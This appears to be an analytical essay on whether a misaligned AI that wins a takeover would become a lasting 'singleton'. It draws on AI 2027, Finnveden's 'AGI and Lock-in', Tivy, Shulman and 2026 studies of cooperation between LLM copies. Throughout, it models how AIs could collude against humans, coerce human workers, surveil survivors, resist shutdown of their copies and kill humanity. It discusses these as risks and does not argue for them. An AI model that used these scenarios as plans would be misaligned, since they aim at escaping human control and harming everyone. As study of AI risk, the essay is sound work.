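A singleton could also form from several AIs with different goals. Suppose A's goal is to make paperclips, B's is to prove theorems, and there are 100 units of resources. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the war destroys 20 units, and the winner takes the remaining 80.

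| | A expects | B expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 0.4 × 80 = 32 |
| Guaranteed split | 58 | 42 |

Each AI gets 10 more units from the split than from war. Any division that gives A between 48 and 68 units is better for both than war, because they share the 20 units that war would destroy. This assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much to each AI. If the first units matter more than later ones, both have a stronger reason to avoid the gamble of war.

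The bargain can fail if the AIs disagree about who would probably win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 units from war, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. The bargain can also fail if one AI's goal rules out sharing. If A wanted a universe without any theorem-proving machines, a guaranteed share for B would defeat A's purpose.

Even a bargain that suits both AIs at first may not last. Suppose that B gives up its weapons as part of the deal and A secretly keeps some. If A now has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, it can expect 72 units from attacking, more than the 58 it agreed to accept. B can foresee this, so it won't disarm. A split is guaranteed only if something stronger than either AI will enforce it.

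### Building the enforcer

Wei Dai's mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (2008) compared two such AIs to companies that can either trade or merge. Trading companies have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of that, but the owners of the new company have to keep making sure that its managers serve them. AIs could merge by building a third AI with the goals they have agreed on and giving it everything they own. They would have to inspect it only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

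Dai proposed that the new AI should maximise a weighted average of the original goals. If an extra unit of resources always adds the same amount to each goal, the new AI maximises the average by spending all 100 units on the goal with the larger weighted return, and B might get no theorems at all. B could still accept if nobody yet knew which goal would take fewer resources to serve, but otherwise it would do better to insist on a fixed share. The problem is smaller if returns diminish. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, weights of 0.54 and 0.46 lead the new AI to divide the resources roughly 58 to 42.

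The parties also have to give the enforcer enough power to overrule them. Forethought describes how two countries could do this by building an AI that understands their treaty and has the goal of enforcing it. Each country would then need to verify that all the military and law-enforcement AIs and robots in both countries were loyal to the treaty. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, it is enough for a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up such an institution and let it defend itself.

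AI 2027 gives a detailed example in which Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart are both misaligned and have different goals. Each persuades its own country's military to build up against the other, and by 2029 both countries have swarms of new weapons. The AIs then propose a peace deal under which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. They design it and its hardware together. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the two AIs, although its official goal is for both nations to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost all humans.

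The replacement happens in stages, which makes cheating dangerous. Suppose each side has 100 units of equally powerful machines, and Consensus-1 already runs on 30 per cent of them. If Agent-5 breaks the deal, it has 70 units against 130, because it must fight the 30 its own side has handed over and all 100 on the Chinese side. When the replacement is 60 per cent complete, it has 40 against 160. Either AI could hide a datacentre, but Consensus-1 would help to find it, using the machines it already runs on that AI's side. Going first needn't be a disadvantage either, because Consensus-1 could still use the machines one side had handed over to fight the other side's AI if it cheated.

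Neither AI has defeated the other by the end of this process, but Consensus-1 has no rival and is the single AI in the six-step argument. A close race therefore doesn't rule out a singleton, because evenly matched AIs have the most to lose from a war.

All this requires abilities that no current AI has. The online post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that future AIs may have no explicit goals to combine, and that reading another AI's code may be as uninformative as a person's brain scan. The second objection is weaker against Dai's proposal, because the parties inspect a machine they are designing to be easy to understand. But they still have to know how to give it a chosen goal. AI 2027 accepts that this is impossible today and assumes that by then the AIs will have solved the problem, which their own makers failed to do.

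A treaty AI that divides territory has an easier job than one that combines goals, because it can protect a border without understanding what happens on either side. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to AI 2027, describes such a deal. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, threaten war against Elara-3, an AI that serves the United States. They estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, but they get three-quarters of space. Elara-3 accepts because a war would kill many of the people it is trying to protect, and because it would rather have a small share than risk losing everything.

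Before this deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 could trust each other because neither could seize power alone. That trust no longer holds, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to defeat them both. They need a version of Consensus-1 that runs on most of the world's AI chips, and making chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power available for AI. The sequel's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it enforced a treaty that upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author was unsure whether this was because of how the world works or a lack of imagination.

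The three original AIs survive in this version and pursue their own goals in their own regions of space. Elara-3 helps create a US-led world government that rules Earth and settles other planets. By Bostrom's definition, however, that government is not the singleton, because Consensus-1 has authority over it and can stop it from taking anything outside its quarter.

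## Does an AI without rivals meet the definition?

The lone AI has suppressed every rival, whether by war or, like Consensus-1, by agreement. It is a singleton only if it is also the highest decision-making agency (step 2) and can hold off external threats (step 3). External threats are those from outside the AI itself, such as human rebels, newly built AIs, asteroids and alien civilisations. Conflicts among the AI's copies and changes in its goals are internal threats.

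### Misalignment is no bar

Neither of the two powers in the definition depends on what the agency wants. Bostrom writes that singletons can be "good, bad, or neutral". In one bad scenario he describes, a state, an elite or a single person gains a decisive lead in superintelligence or nanotechnology, uses it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources, and perhaps forms a singleton. LessWrong's entry adds that a singleton could be an unfriendly AI and might wipe out civilisation on coming to power.

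An AI's goals still matter indirectly, because preventing threats takes constant effort and an AI will do it only if its goals give it a reason to.

### Having no rivals and preventing new ones

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having an air force. The Allies had no German rival in 1919, but they had one twenty years later because they had stopped enforcing the limits.

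To prevent a new rival, an agency has to be fast enough. Let *R* be the time somebody needs to become a rival, *D* the time the AI needs to notice, and *S* the time it then needs to stop them. The AI can prevent this rival if

*D* + *S* < *R*.

An AI may have no rivals today only because nobody has finished building one, so its safety depends on whether it can detect and stop threats in time. Suppose the survivors of a takeover need ten years to rebuild the industry behind a rival AI. If the lone AI spots the work after two years and can destroy it within a month, the survivors don't threaten it. But it is still vulnerable if somebody can write a destructive computer worm in three months and it notices only when the worm strikes.

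Comparisons of ability can hide this gap. Bostrom lists "superpowers" that would help an AI take over, such as hacking, strategy and technology research. *Superintelligence 8* counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could therefore gain all of these superpowers by wrecking civilisation, yet be no better than before at deflecting an asteroid or replacing its own chips.

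### An AI that controls all industry and arms

An AI that runs every mine, factory, power station and weapon is the clearest candidate for a singleton. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a late stage of automation at which humans would be "worse than useless" at any physical task with a measurable result, such as mining ore or launching a rocket. Every country would then rely wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

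A lone AI that controlled all these machines would have both powers in Bostrom's definition. It would decide who gets electricity and food, which is a stronger form of control than taxation. Rebels would have to steal their weapons from it or make them by hand. If they destroyed a thousand of its robots a week while its factories made five thousand, its army would still grow. On Earth, this AI would be a singleton, provided the machines act as one agency.

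### An AI that still depends on human labour

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population, which AIs would reach when they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world before then and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He points out that sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't, and that a useful humanoid robot must also be cheap, durable and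 easy to repair. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so progress in AI could remove much of the limitation.

An AI could depend on workers and still be a singleton, provided they couldn't overrule it by refusing to work. Every human ruler has depended on farmers. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, according to an essay on the AI Impacts blog. If they last six years and their ages are evenly spread, an AI whose chip-makers went on strike would lose about a sixth of its computing power in a year. If the AI controlled the strikers' food supply, they could not hold out for nearly that long. Power-station crews would have more leverage, because a blackout could stop the AI within hours unless it had its own power supply.

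The AI couldn't threaten to kill all its workers, since carrying out the threat would destroy it too, but it could punish some of them. How well that works depends partly on how many workers it needs. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number is more like tens of millions, because jobs such as connecting cables in crawl spaces or clearing a fault at a mine in Chile are scattered all over the world. A smaller workforce would be easier to guard, but each worker would be harder to replace.

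Some workers could also resist without striking. Lee notes that running a chip factory takes a lot of unwritten knowledge, and that if everyone in the industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart it. An engineer with such knowledge could choose a slightly wrong setting and blame bad luck. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on this work, and that a capable enough AI could learn it by trial and error.

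A plague among the workers would endanger the AI even if they were all obedient, so it would have to protect them for its own safety. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) makes the general point that an AI population which depends entirely on humans to restore it after failures can't outlive those humans.

The AI is therefore a singleton if it can break or outlast any strike by its workers and can keep enough of them alive. If the workers could realistically organise and shut it down, they are a rival, and the AI hasn't completed step 1. If they could shut it down only by all acting at once, and its surveillance makes that impossible, the AI remains in control.

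The AI's position would probably improve with time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that dependence on resources under human control is "neither binary nor permanent". It describes machine-run industry in space that would at first need parts from Earth but gradually make more of its own over several decades or a century. If an AI built such an industry without winning on Earth, there would be no singleton, because each side would have an independent power within reach.

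### An AI with survivors who could rebuild

Suppose an AI wins by disabling its opponents' computers and weapons. It has five thousand robots on one continent. On another, thirty million people have no working computers but still know how computers are made. Nobody can challenge the AI today, but it doesn't govern the second continent, so it lacks effective control over a major part of its domain.

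Whether the AI can stop the survivors depends on how quickly each side grows. If the number of robots doubles every year, the AI has about five million after ten years and five billion after twenty, so survivors who need thirty years to rebuild would be far too late. If the number doubles only every five years, the AI has 320,000 robots after thirty years, and the survivors might have a chance.

Rebuilding advanced AI would be slow and hard to hide. The AI Impacts essay notes that each stage of making the best chips depends on a few key companies, and that the stages take place in different parts of the world. But if the AI still relied on a handful of power stations, the survivors might be able to challenge it with explosives, without building an AI of their own.

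This AI isn't a singleton yet, even if it is sure to become one. Similarly, the United States in 1945 might have been able to win supremacy but didn't already have it. The AI becomes a singleton once it can see what the survivors are doing and reach them in time, even if it doesn't kill or move them.

### An AI that could rule but leaves humans alone

In the discussion under Grace's post, Sebastian Hagen described a singleton as something that has gained ultimate power and keeps it, however little it uses that power. An AI that could rule but lets humans run their own affairs fits this description as long as it can still step in.

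The definition is harder to apply when the humans start to build another AI. Hagen suggested that a singleton could sabotage the project, or let it finish and contain the result, since a large enough head start in hardware would make containment safe. It could do either by interfering with machines, without attacking anyone. If it did neither, it would remain a singleton until the new AI became too strong for it to stop, and would then be one of two powers.

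An AI might also leave humans alone by moving to another star. The nearest one beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years from Earth, so news of a rival on Earth would take more than four years to reach the AI, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to arrive. *D* + *S* is therefore at least 46 years, and humans who could build a rival in 30 years would finish before the AI could stop them. To remain a singleton, the AI would have to leave behind a guard with the authority to act without waiting for orders.

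It isn't clear that many misaligned AIs would be so restrained. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers the objection that an AI which doesn't need humans can leave them alone. It answers that humans need land, food and energy, and that the AI may want the same resources. Humans have enough leverage to protect themselves only while the AI's dependence on them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose human labour is worth 10 units to the AI, it would lose 5 in a conflict, and humans need 12. Humans are safe because the total of 15 is more than 12. If robots reduce the value of human labour to 4, the total falls to 9 and humans are no longer safe.

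The paper concedes that AI-driven growth could leave humans needing only a very small share of the economy, and that the AI's goals may not be insatiable. It also considers laws that would still protect humans after they had lost their leverage. Either another AI or a constraint inside the ruling AI would have to enforce such laws. If another AI could enforce them against the ruling AI, the enforcer would be at the highest level instead.

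### An AI that has killed everyone

Bostrom gives taxation and territorial allocation as examples of the "major features of its domain" that a singleton controls. Neither applies to an AI that has killed everyone, but the AI still decides where matter and energy go and which machines get built, and these are the major features of a world without people. LessWrong's entry also states that a singleton "doesn't have to support a civilization".

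The phrase "world order" fits less well, because an order normally has more than one member. An AI that ran thousands of subordinate systems would still be at the top of a hierarchy. If a single program did everything itself, "highest level" would mean little, but one power would still be in charge of the planet.

A more serious doubt is whether the AI could survive. Robinson Crusoe joked that he was king of his island, but he could not have kept out a warship or cured himself of a serious disease. Cotra points out that AIs would die too if they killed every human before becoming self-sufficient, and the AI Impacts essay calls doing so suicide.

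That may be a little too strong, since the AI would only have to last until it could make its own chips. If chips wear out through use and keep well in storage, an AI that ran on a tenth of the world's chips at a time could make a six-year supply last for sixty years. Lee estimates that restarting the chip industry without its staff might take decades, so the AI might last just long enough. It would also have to keep some power stations running, although it would need little else from the grid once there were no humans to supply.

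During those decades, a few breakdowns could destroy the AI, since nobody would be left to repair it. It would have no rivals but would still be unable to prevent threats to its own existence. However, an AI that was already self-sufficient when it killed everyone would be a singleton from the start.

### An AI that finishes its goal and stops

The mathematical AI in Bostrom's example turns the solar system into a calculating device. Suppose instead that it takes over only the Earth's computers, kills nobody, finds the solution within a month and then does nothing more. It may well be a singleton for that month, because the definition doesn't require permanence.

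Afterwards, the AI no longer notices or responds to threats. Its weapons may still exist, but nobody is using them, and humans can take their computers back. The world would again have several powers, unless the AI had done too much damage for humans to recover. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for this by claiming only that an institution could pursue its values until something outside stopped it or "until the values in question imply that they should stop".

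The AI's rule could outlast its activity in two ways. It might sleep and leave an alarm to wake it when somebody threatens it. It would remain a singleton as long as the alarm worked, just as a king remains king while he sleeps. Or it might leave behind automatic weapons. A minefield is not a decision-making agency, but a defence system that could recognise new threats and plan against them would be a successor to the AI and would hold supreme power in its place.

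Few goals may have such a clear end. An AI that wanted to be certain its solution was correct could keep checking it forever, and one that wanted the solution to survive would have to guard it. Either would have a reason to stay in power long after it finished the original work.

### How a dominant power could hold off outsiders

Of these six AIs, the one with full control of industry and arms has the strongest claim to be a singleton. The best argument that it could hold off outsiders for a very long time comes from *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues define a "dominant institution" by three premises:

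- It has uncontested military and economic dominance.
- It can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its goals.
- It tries to survive and to keep its coercive power for as long as possible.

Loyal agents can do every job the institution depends on, from commanding its forces to producing its energy. This makes strikes harmless and removes the danger that its soldiers will join a coup. Outsiders can then hurt the institution only by acting against it, and it can have them watched.

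At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips whose combined computing power was probably similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years, the cost would be about $2.3 trillion a year at the faster rate, but still over $100 trillion at the slower one. An AI that owned all the chips could also build more of them, and it might have far fewer people to watch.

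The watchers would make mistakes, but a serious plot needs many steps. If a plot takes ten suspicious steps and the watchers miss each one half the time, about one plot in a thousand succeeds. That is too many for an institution meant to last millions of years, which could face far more than a thousand plots. If the watchers miss only one step in ten, one plot in ten billion succeeds. Finnveden and colleagues also expect the institution to learn from every failure.

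Watching other AIs is harder than watching people because a loyal AI might not understand what a much more capable one was doing. The institution might therefore have to use the best AI available or ban any AI more capable than its own.

Finnveden and colleagues think that total surveillance is probably unnecessary, because controlling weapons and departures into space would mostly be enough. The institution could use its spare copies to recover from any attack that wasn't worldwide. An emigrant could build a new civilisation out of its reach and come back with an army, but that danger would end once the institution controlled all the accessible resources in space.

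Ideas matter less to an institution that relies on AIs than to human dictators, who depend on supporters whose minds might change. There are two possible exceptions. Some arguments might alter the goals of the institution's own AIs, and somebody might invent a better kind of AI than the one it uses.

### Disasters, aliens and cyberattacks

A natural disaster could still destroy an AI without rivals. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's 2020 estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. This risk becomes large over the periods they have in mind. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a disaster is about 37 per cent over a million years and less than 1 in 20,000 over ten million.

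Their argument therefore depends on an AI civilisation being much hardier than humanity, and they give good reasons to expect this. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because dust blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, and it too did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. Pandemics wouldn't affect an AI unless it needed human workers. If these advantages made the risk a hundred times smaller, the AI would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving for a million years and a 90 per cent chance of surviving for ten million.

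Machines also have weaknesses of their own. Cotra mentions that a self-sufficient AI population might have to protect itself against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Ord's estimate is for humanity, so it doesn't measure that danger to an AI. The AI would also have to leave the Earth eventually, because scientists expect the Sun to swallow the planet in seven or eight billion years. Finnveden and colleagues think millions of years would be more than enough time to reach other solar systems.

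Alien civilisations remain the main exception. One might be able to conquer occupied territory, depending on whether attack or defence is easier in space, which nobody knows. But Finnveden and colleagues cite modelling from 2022 which suggests that we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even if aliens are fairly common. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. If one institution controls such a group of galaxies by then, no outsider can disturb it after that.

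Cyberattack is a more immediate concern, and Finnveden and colleagues call it their main uncertainty about attacks from within the institution's domain. Some hacks might cause worldwide damage only if power is highly centralised. Spare copies in different countries protect against local accidents such as earthquakes, but identical copies have the same security flaws, so one piece of malware could disable all of them. Running different software in different places would reduce this risk but might make it harder to keep the copies in agreement.

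### The wise-singleton threshold

Bostrom's thought experiment about a patient agent with no opponents is also relevant to natural threats. He defines the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" as the level of ability such an agent would need to colonise much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to existential risks, and "singleton" is used loosely to mean internally coordinated and without opponents.

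Human intelligence would be enough to pass the threshold and, according to *Superintelligence 8*, so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. The threshold is so low because a wise singleton could put off dangerous inventions for centuries while it improved its safety methods, without anyone overtaking it. Once it was well established, it would probably keep growing until it had access to resources that could support at least 10^85 computations.

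Bostrom suggests that humans may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* objected that people then were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to people with modern technology. Another replied that Stone Age humans had spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees had not done.

If the threshold is this low, almost any lone AI that could sustain itself would be above it. But this would not make the AI a singleton by the 2005 definition, which requires the ability to prevent opponents, because the threshold applies only when there are no opponents. An AI could be well above the threshold and still lose to survivors on another continent, who might be above it too, since human abilities are enough.

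The threshold also assumes wisdom, which a lone AI might lack. An AI could destroy itself without any opponent if it killed its workers a few years too early, or tried a dangerous physics experiment to get results sooner. Bostrom's argument shows that nature would be a weak obstacle to a careful AI with no rivals.

### Which premises a lone AI meets

Finnveden and colleagues write about institutions that people might set up on purpose, and they explicitly leave aside what would be possible after an AI takeover. Their reasoning applies to a lone AI only if that AI meets the same three premises.

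An AI with full control of industry and arms has uncontested dominance. So does an AI that monitors humans but otherwise leaves them alone, or one that has killed everyone and can maintain itself. An AI that depends on human labour may be militarily dominant, but its workers can still harm it by refusing to work. If humans survive on another continent, an AI has to extend its reach there before it can monitor them.

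The supply of loyal agents is less certain. A human institution would have to solve the alignment problem to get them, and a lone AI would face its own version of that problem. Its makers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it might do no better with its successors. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could solve the problem, and some of their reasons apply to the AI too. Agents of about human ability would be enough. With no competitors, the AI could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying an agent's internal workings in detail before trusting it. It could also copy itself, although the copies might not stay loyal to one another.

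A long-term goal normally gives an AI a reason to stay in power. An AI that stops when its work is done has no such reason, so the argument doesn't apply to it after that point.

A lone AI that met all three premises would be the highest decision-making agency on Earth, and it could probably hold off outside threats for millions of years. The main reason for doubt is cyberattack. Aliens could also arrive in that time, but this is unlikely. Steps 2 and 3 therefore hold for outside threats. The AI's ability to prevent internal threats depends on whether its copies would stay united and its goals would stay the same.

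## Would it remain one agent?

Step 4 of the argument is the claim that an AI that had defeated every rival would remain one agency. But it could still break up from within.

An AI running a planet would have to operate and defend mines, factories and power stations while watching for new rivals. It couldn't do this well from one place. A signal through optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, and the equipment that protects a power line from a short circuit often has to act faster than that. The AI would therefore consist of many instances, separate running copies of the same or similar software, each with its own task and information.

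Instances can disagree even if they are all loyal. The one that runs the power grid might expect a storm and want to keep power in reserve, while the one that runs the factories hasn't seen the weather data and wants the power to build robots. They can settle this by sharing the data. Factions form only if groups of instances want different things and can act on their own. For example, if the AI trains the grid instance by rewarding it for avoiding blackouts, that instance may come to want to avoid blackouts for its own sake. It might then resist an order to switch off half the grid, even if the order served the AI's overall goal.

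### Specialised parts and their interests

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay by the magazine's editor-at-large, Wolf Tivy, argues that such divisions would destroy any singleton. The case has four premises:

1. Running a world takes specialised parts.
2. These parts acquire interests of their own, even if they agree on ultimate values.
3. Without an outside enemy, nothing forces them to cooperate.
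4. No system of reasoning can fully vouch for itself, so the parts can't overcome their distrust by proof.

Tivy concludes that "Taking over the world is fatal", because the winner would lose both its unity and its values.

The need for specialised parts is hard to deny. Tivy adds that uncertainty creates parts too. An AI might not know whether to base its economy on ordinary industry or self-replicating nanotechnology, and might have to build both to find out. The two would then compete for space and resources.

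It is less clear that the parts would acquire interests of their own. Tivy's examples are intelligence agencies, military branches, profit-driven industries and powerful cities, which all consist of people. An admiral whose fleet is scrapped loses rank and perhaps a job, so admirals have personal reasons to defend their fleets, apart from national defence. An instance of an AI may have no such personal stake.

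Whether a misaligned AI and its copies would remain one agent depends on whether its goal is agent-relative. Imagine two exact copies, A and B, whose processors are both failing, with only one replacement available. If they fight over it, each has a 30 per cent chance of getting it, and the fight has a 40 per cent chance of destroying it. A is better placed to do the work, so it would prove 50 theorems with the processor, while B would prove 30. The table shows how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B, under two goals.

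| | Goal: "my survival" | Goal: "as many theorems as possible" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gets the processor | 1, 0 | 50, 50 |
| B gets the processor | 0, 1 | 30, 30 |
| They fight | 0.3, 0.3 | 24, 24 |

Two copies of an AI, A and B, might need a processor that can run only one of them. If both want theorems proved, they agree that A should have the processor, and B has no reason to object to its own shutdown. If each wants its own survival, each would rather fight than give up the processor. The copies have the same code and their goals are worded identically, but "my" refers to a different copy in each case. They could toss a coin for the processor, but the loser would then have a reason to break the agreement and fight.

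The copies may also disagree about the facts. Perhaps B thinks it would prove 60 theorems and A only 40. By B's estimate, yielding would still produce 40 theorems and a fight only 30 on average, so B would rather yield. But distrust can bring the conflict back. If A suspects that B's goal has changed and that B would prove no theorems, A expects none from yielding and 15 from a fight. Copies with a shared goal therefore need to be able to check that they still share it.

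Designers may find it hard to avoid agent-relative goals. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that humans partly have such goals, so copies of one human brain could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. Shulman describes how even a selfish mind could avoid this conflict if it can edit its copies. If A is about to create B and C and cares equally about both, A will best serve its own goals by making B and C care equally about each other.

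### How copies of today's models cooperate

Copies of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, share the same training and differ only in the instructions and other information they have received since. Researchers have tested whether this similarity is enough to make them work together.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten instances of one model a task in which they lost nothing by helping each other. Each instance held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from others to finish its own jobs. An instance that sent a piece also kept it. All had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Over 20 rounds, a simple program that always asked for pieces, shared them and submitted jobs completed about 204 jobs. Ten instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that, and ten of OpenAI's o3 only 17 per cent.

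To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, the o3 group rose to 95 per cent. When the system made all the requests and the instances only had to answer, the group reached 15 per cent. The group's main problem was therefore that its instances failed to share information. The environment credited each instance with the revenue from its own jobs, and some instances behaved as if they were competing, although they gained nothing by withholding information. A small bonus for sharing greatly improved the results of the groups that had withheld it. This gives Tivy some support, because keeping separate scores may have been enough to make copies act against their shared instructions.

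Instances that are trying to cooperate can also do it badly. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two instances of the same model different features to add to the same software. The instances worked on separate machines but could message each other, and their combined code had to pass the tests for both features. On 652 such tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one instance doing both jobs. The instances sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing, most of which looks more like a lack of skill than rivalry.

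Cooperation also varies between models and with their instructions. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of copies of the same model could contribute tokens to a common pool, with no manager and no communication. The cooperation rate was 100 per cent for Claude, 64 per cent for DeepSeek and zero for Qwen. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that models produced after researchers assigned them an attitude. Two aggressive strategies from Claude 4.6 never cooperated with each other, two cooperative ones did so 99 per cent of the time, and a mixed pair did so about 30 per cent of the time. Different instructions can thus stop copies with identical training from cooperating.

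Copies might cooperate better if they know that they are copies. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four instances of a model played 20 rounds of a game in which each could contribute up to 10 points a round to a common pool. Some groups were told that they were playing against themselves, others only that they were playing against "another AI agent". Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to favour the common good, contributed up to about 2.5 points more if told it was playing against itself. But a Llama 4 model with selfish instructions stopped contributing earlier if told the same. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

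Knowing that the other player is similar can give even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the arms race described earlier, with defecting in place of arming. But if the other player is sure to choose as you do, you will either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent, and asked each for a single decision, repeating the test ten times at each level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100 per cent.

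This kind of cooperation may not extend to a planet full of instances. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation became very difficult with more than two players, and their theory helps to explain why. If *n* agents each expect every other to follow their change of strategy with probability *b*, their equilibrium payoffs can fall short of the best common strategy by up to a fraction 1 − *b*^(*n*−1) of the gap between the game's best and worst payoffs. When *b* is 95 per cent, the maximum shortfall is 5 per cent of that gap for two agents but over 99 per cent for a hundred. Exact copies lose nothing, however many there are. However, the theory assumes that all players are in the same position, which would not be true of instances in different roles, such as grid operator and soldier.

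These experiments make it hard to believe that copies cooperate automatically, but they are weaker evidence about the lone AI. An AI whose instances worked together as badly as the o3 group could hardly have defeated the rest of the world, so the lone AI must have solved most of these problems before it won. However, it solved them while it still had enemies, and its instances may cooperate less well without them.

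### After the last enemy

Tivy argues that minds and political systems are united only while they pursue narrow aims against outside resistance, and that within a power that rules everything, each part starts to seek independence from the others. The argument has some historical support, since the United States and the Soviet Union were allies until 1945 and became opponents within about two years of defeating Germany.

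Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a counterexample to Tivy's premise. From the 1630s to 1853, it faced no serious foreign threat for most of the time and had almost no internal war, although more than 200 feudal lords had their own soldiers. The shoguns made the lords spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. The system fell apart after American warships arrived, which is the reverse of what we would expect from Tivy's premise. Fear of the central power can therefore be a reason to cooperate, as outside danger is.

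A faction also needs a reasonable chance of winning. Suppose a plot within the AI needs 500 instances, and each one approached has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If the instances decide independently, the chance that nobody reports the plot is less than one in 100 billion. But copies don't decide independently. If the army consists of copies of one instance, and that instance would join a plot, they might all join. The AI would be safer with several kinds of soldier that watched one another, even if one kind was slightly better at fighting.

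Tivy doubts that any ruler could supervise so many parts. A superintelligent dictator would either lose touch with the system or absorb so much of its chaos that it lost its own coherence. This would be a serious problem for a human, who has only one mind, but an AI can assign copies of itself to supervise. If each supervisor watches ten instances, and further supervisors watch the supervisors in the same ratio, a million workers need six levels of supervisors. That is about 111,000 supervisors, which adds about 11 per cent to the number of instances.

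The supervisors might still miss something, since a specialist usually knows more about its work than its supervisor does. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that they don't have to understand everything, because they only need to prevent catastrophic actions. In its example, researchers spend a long time on a topic, and copies that spend much less time on it must approve each new design. Their short exposure makes the copies less likely to be swayed by whatever might change the researchers' minds.

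### Copied minds and the price of loyalty

Shulman gives the most detailed account of how a group of copies could stay united. He writes about uploaded human minds, but the method would also suit an AI. The group saves a version of a mind and tests it with interviews, staged temptations and direct inspection of the software. For each job, the group runs a fresh copy of the saved version for a short time and then deletes it, so no copy lives long enough to develop new loyalties. Shulman suggests that billions of these copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. The method works only if the copies accept deletion, as the self-sacrificing members of his groups would.

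The tests could be very thorough, because the group only has to test a saved version once, however many copies it makes. If it tests one version for a thousand hours and then makes a million copies, that is 3.6 seconds of testing per copy. Some jobs take longer to learn than a copy is supposed to run, but the group can train one copy, save it again and test the new version before copying it.

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that organisms and organisations often achieve a lot of loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. A team, for example, shares values more than a nation does. He suggests this is because parts adapt to local conditions, and their values may change as they do. If a mind's values were a small file, separate from its skills, the group could give every copy the same file. But values may be mixed up with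 the rest of the mind, and then finding and removing differences between copies could take a lot of effort.

Hanson also thinks that running only short-lived copies of one central mind would greatly reduce innovation. When copies adapt to different tasks, it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. Agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, as the software teams in *CooperBench* show. Hanson adds that property rights, contracts and trade already cheaply provide many of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values.

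This is a good argument against the view that groups of copies would take over the world by outcompeting everyone else. It is weaker against a lone AI. Having no competitors removes one reason for the AI's parts to cooperate, as Tivy says, but it also lets the AI use resets, tests and supervisors, and choose slower, less specialised parts that are easier to control.

The saved version might also have a flaw that the tests don't find. All its copies would share the flaw and might turn against the AI's original goal together. That would be a change of goal rather than a split, unless other parts of the AI came from a different saved version and stayed loyal.

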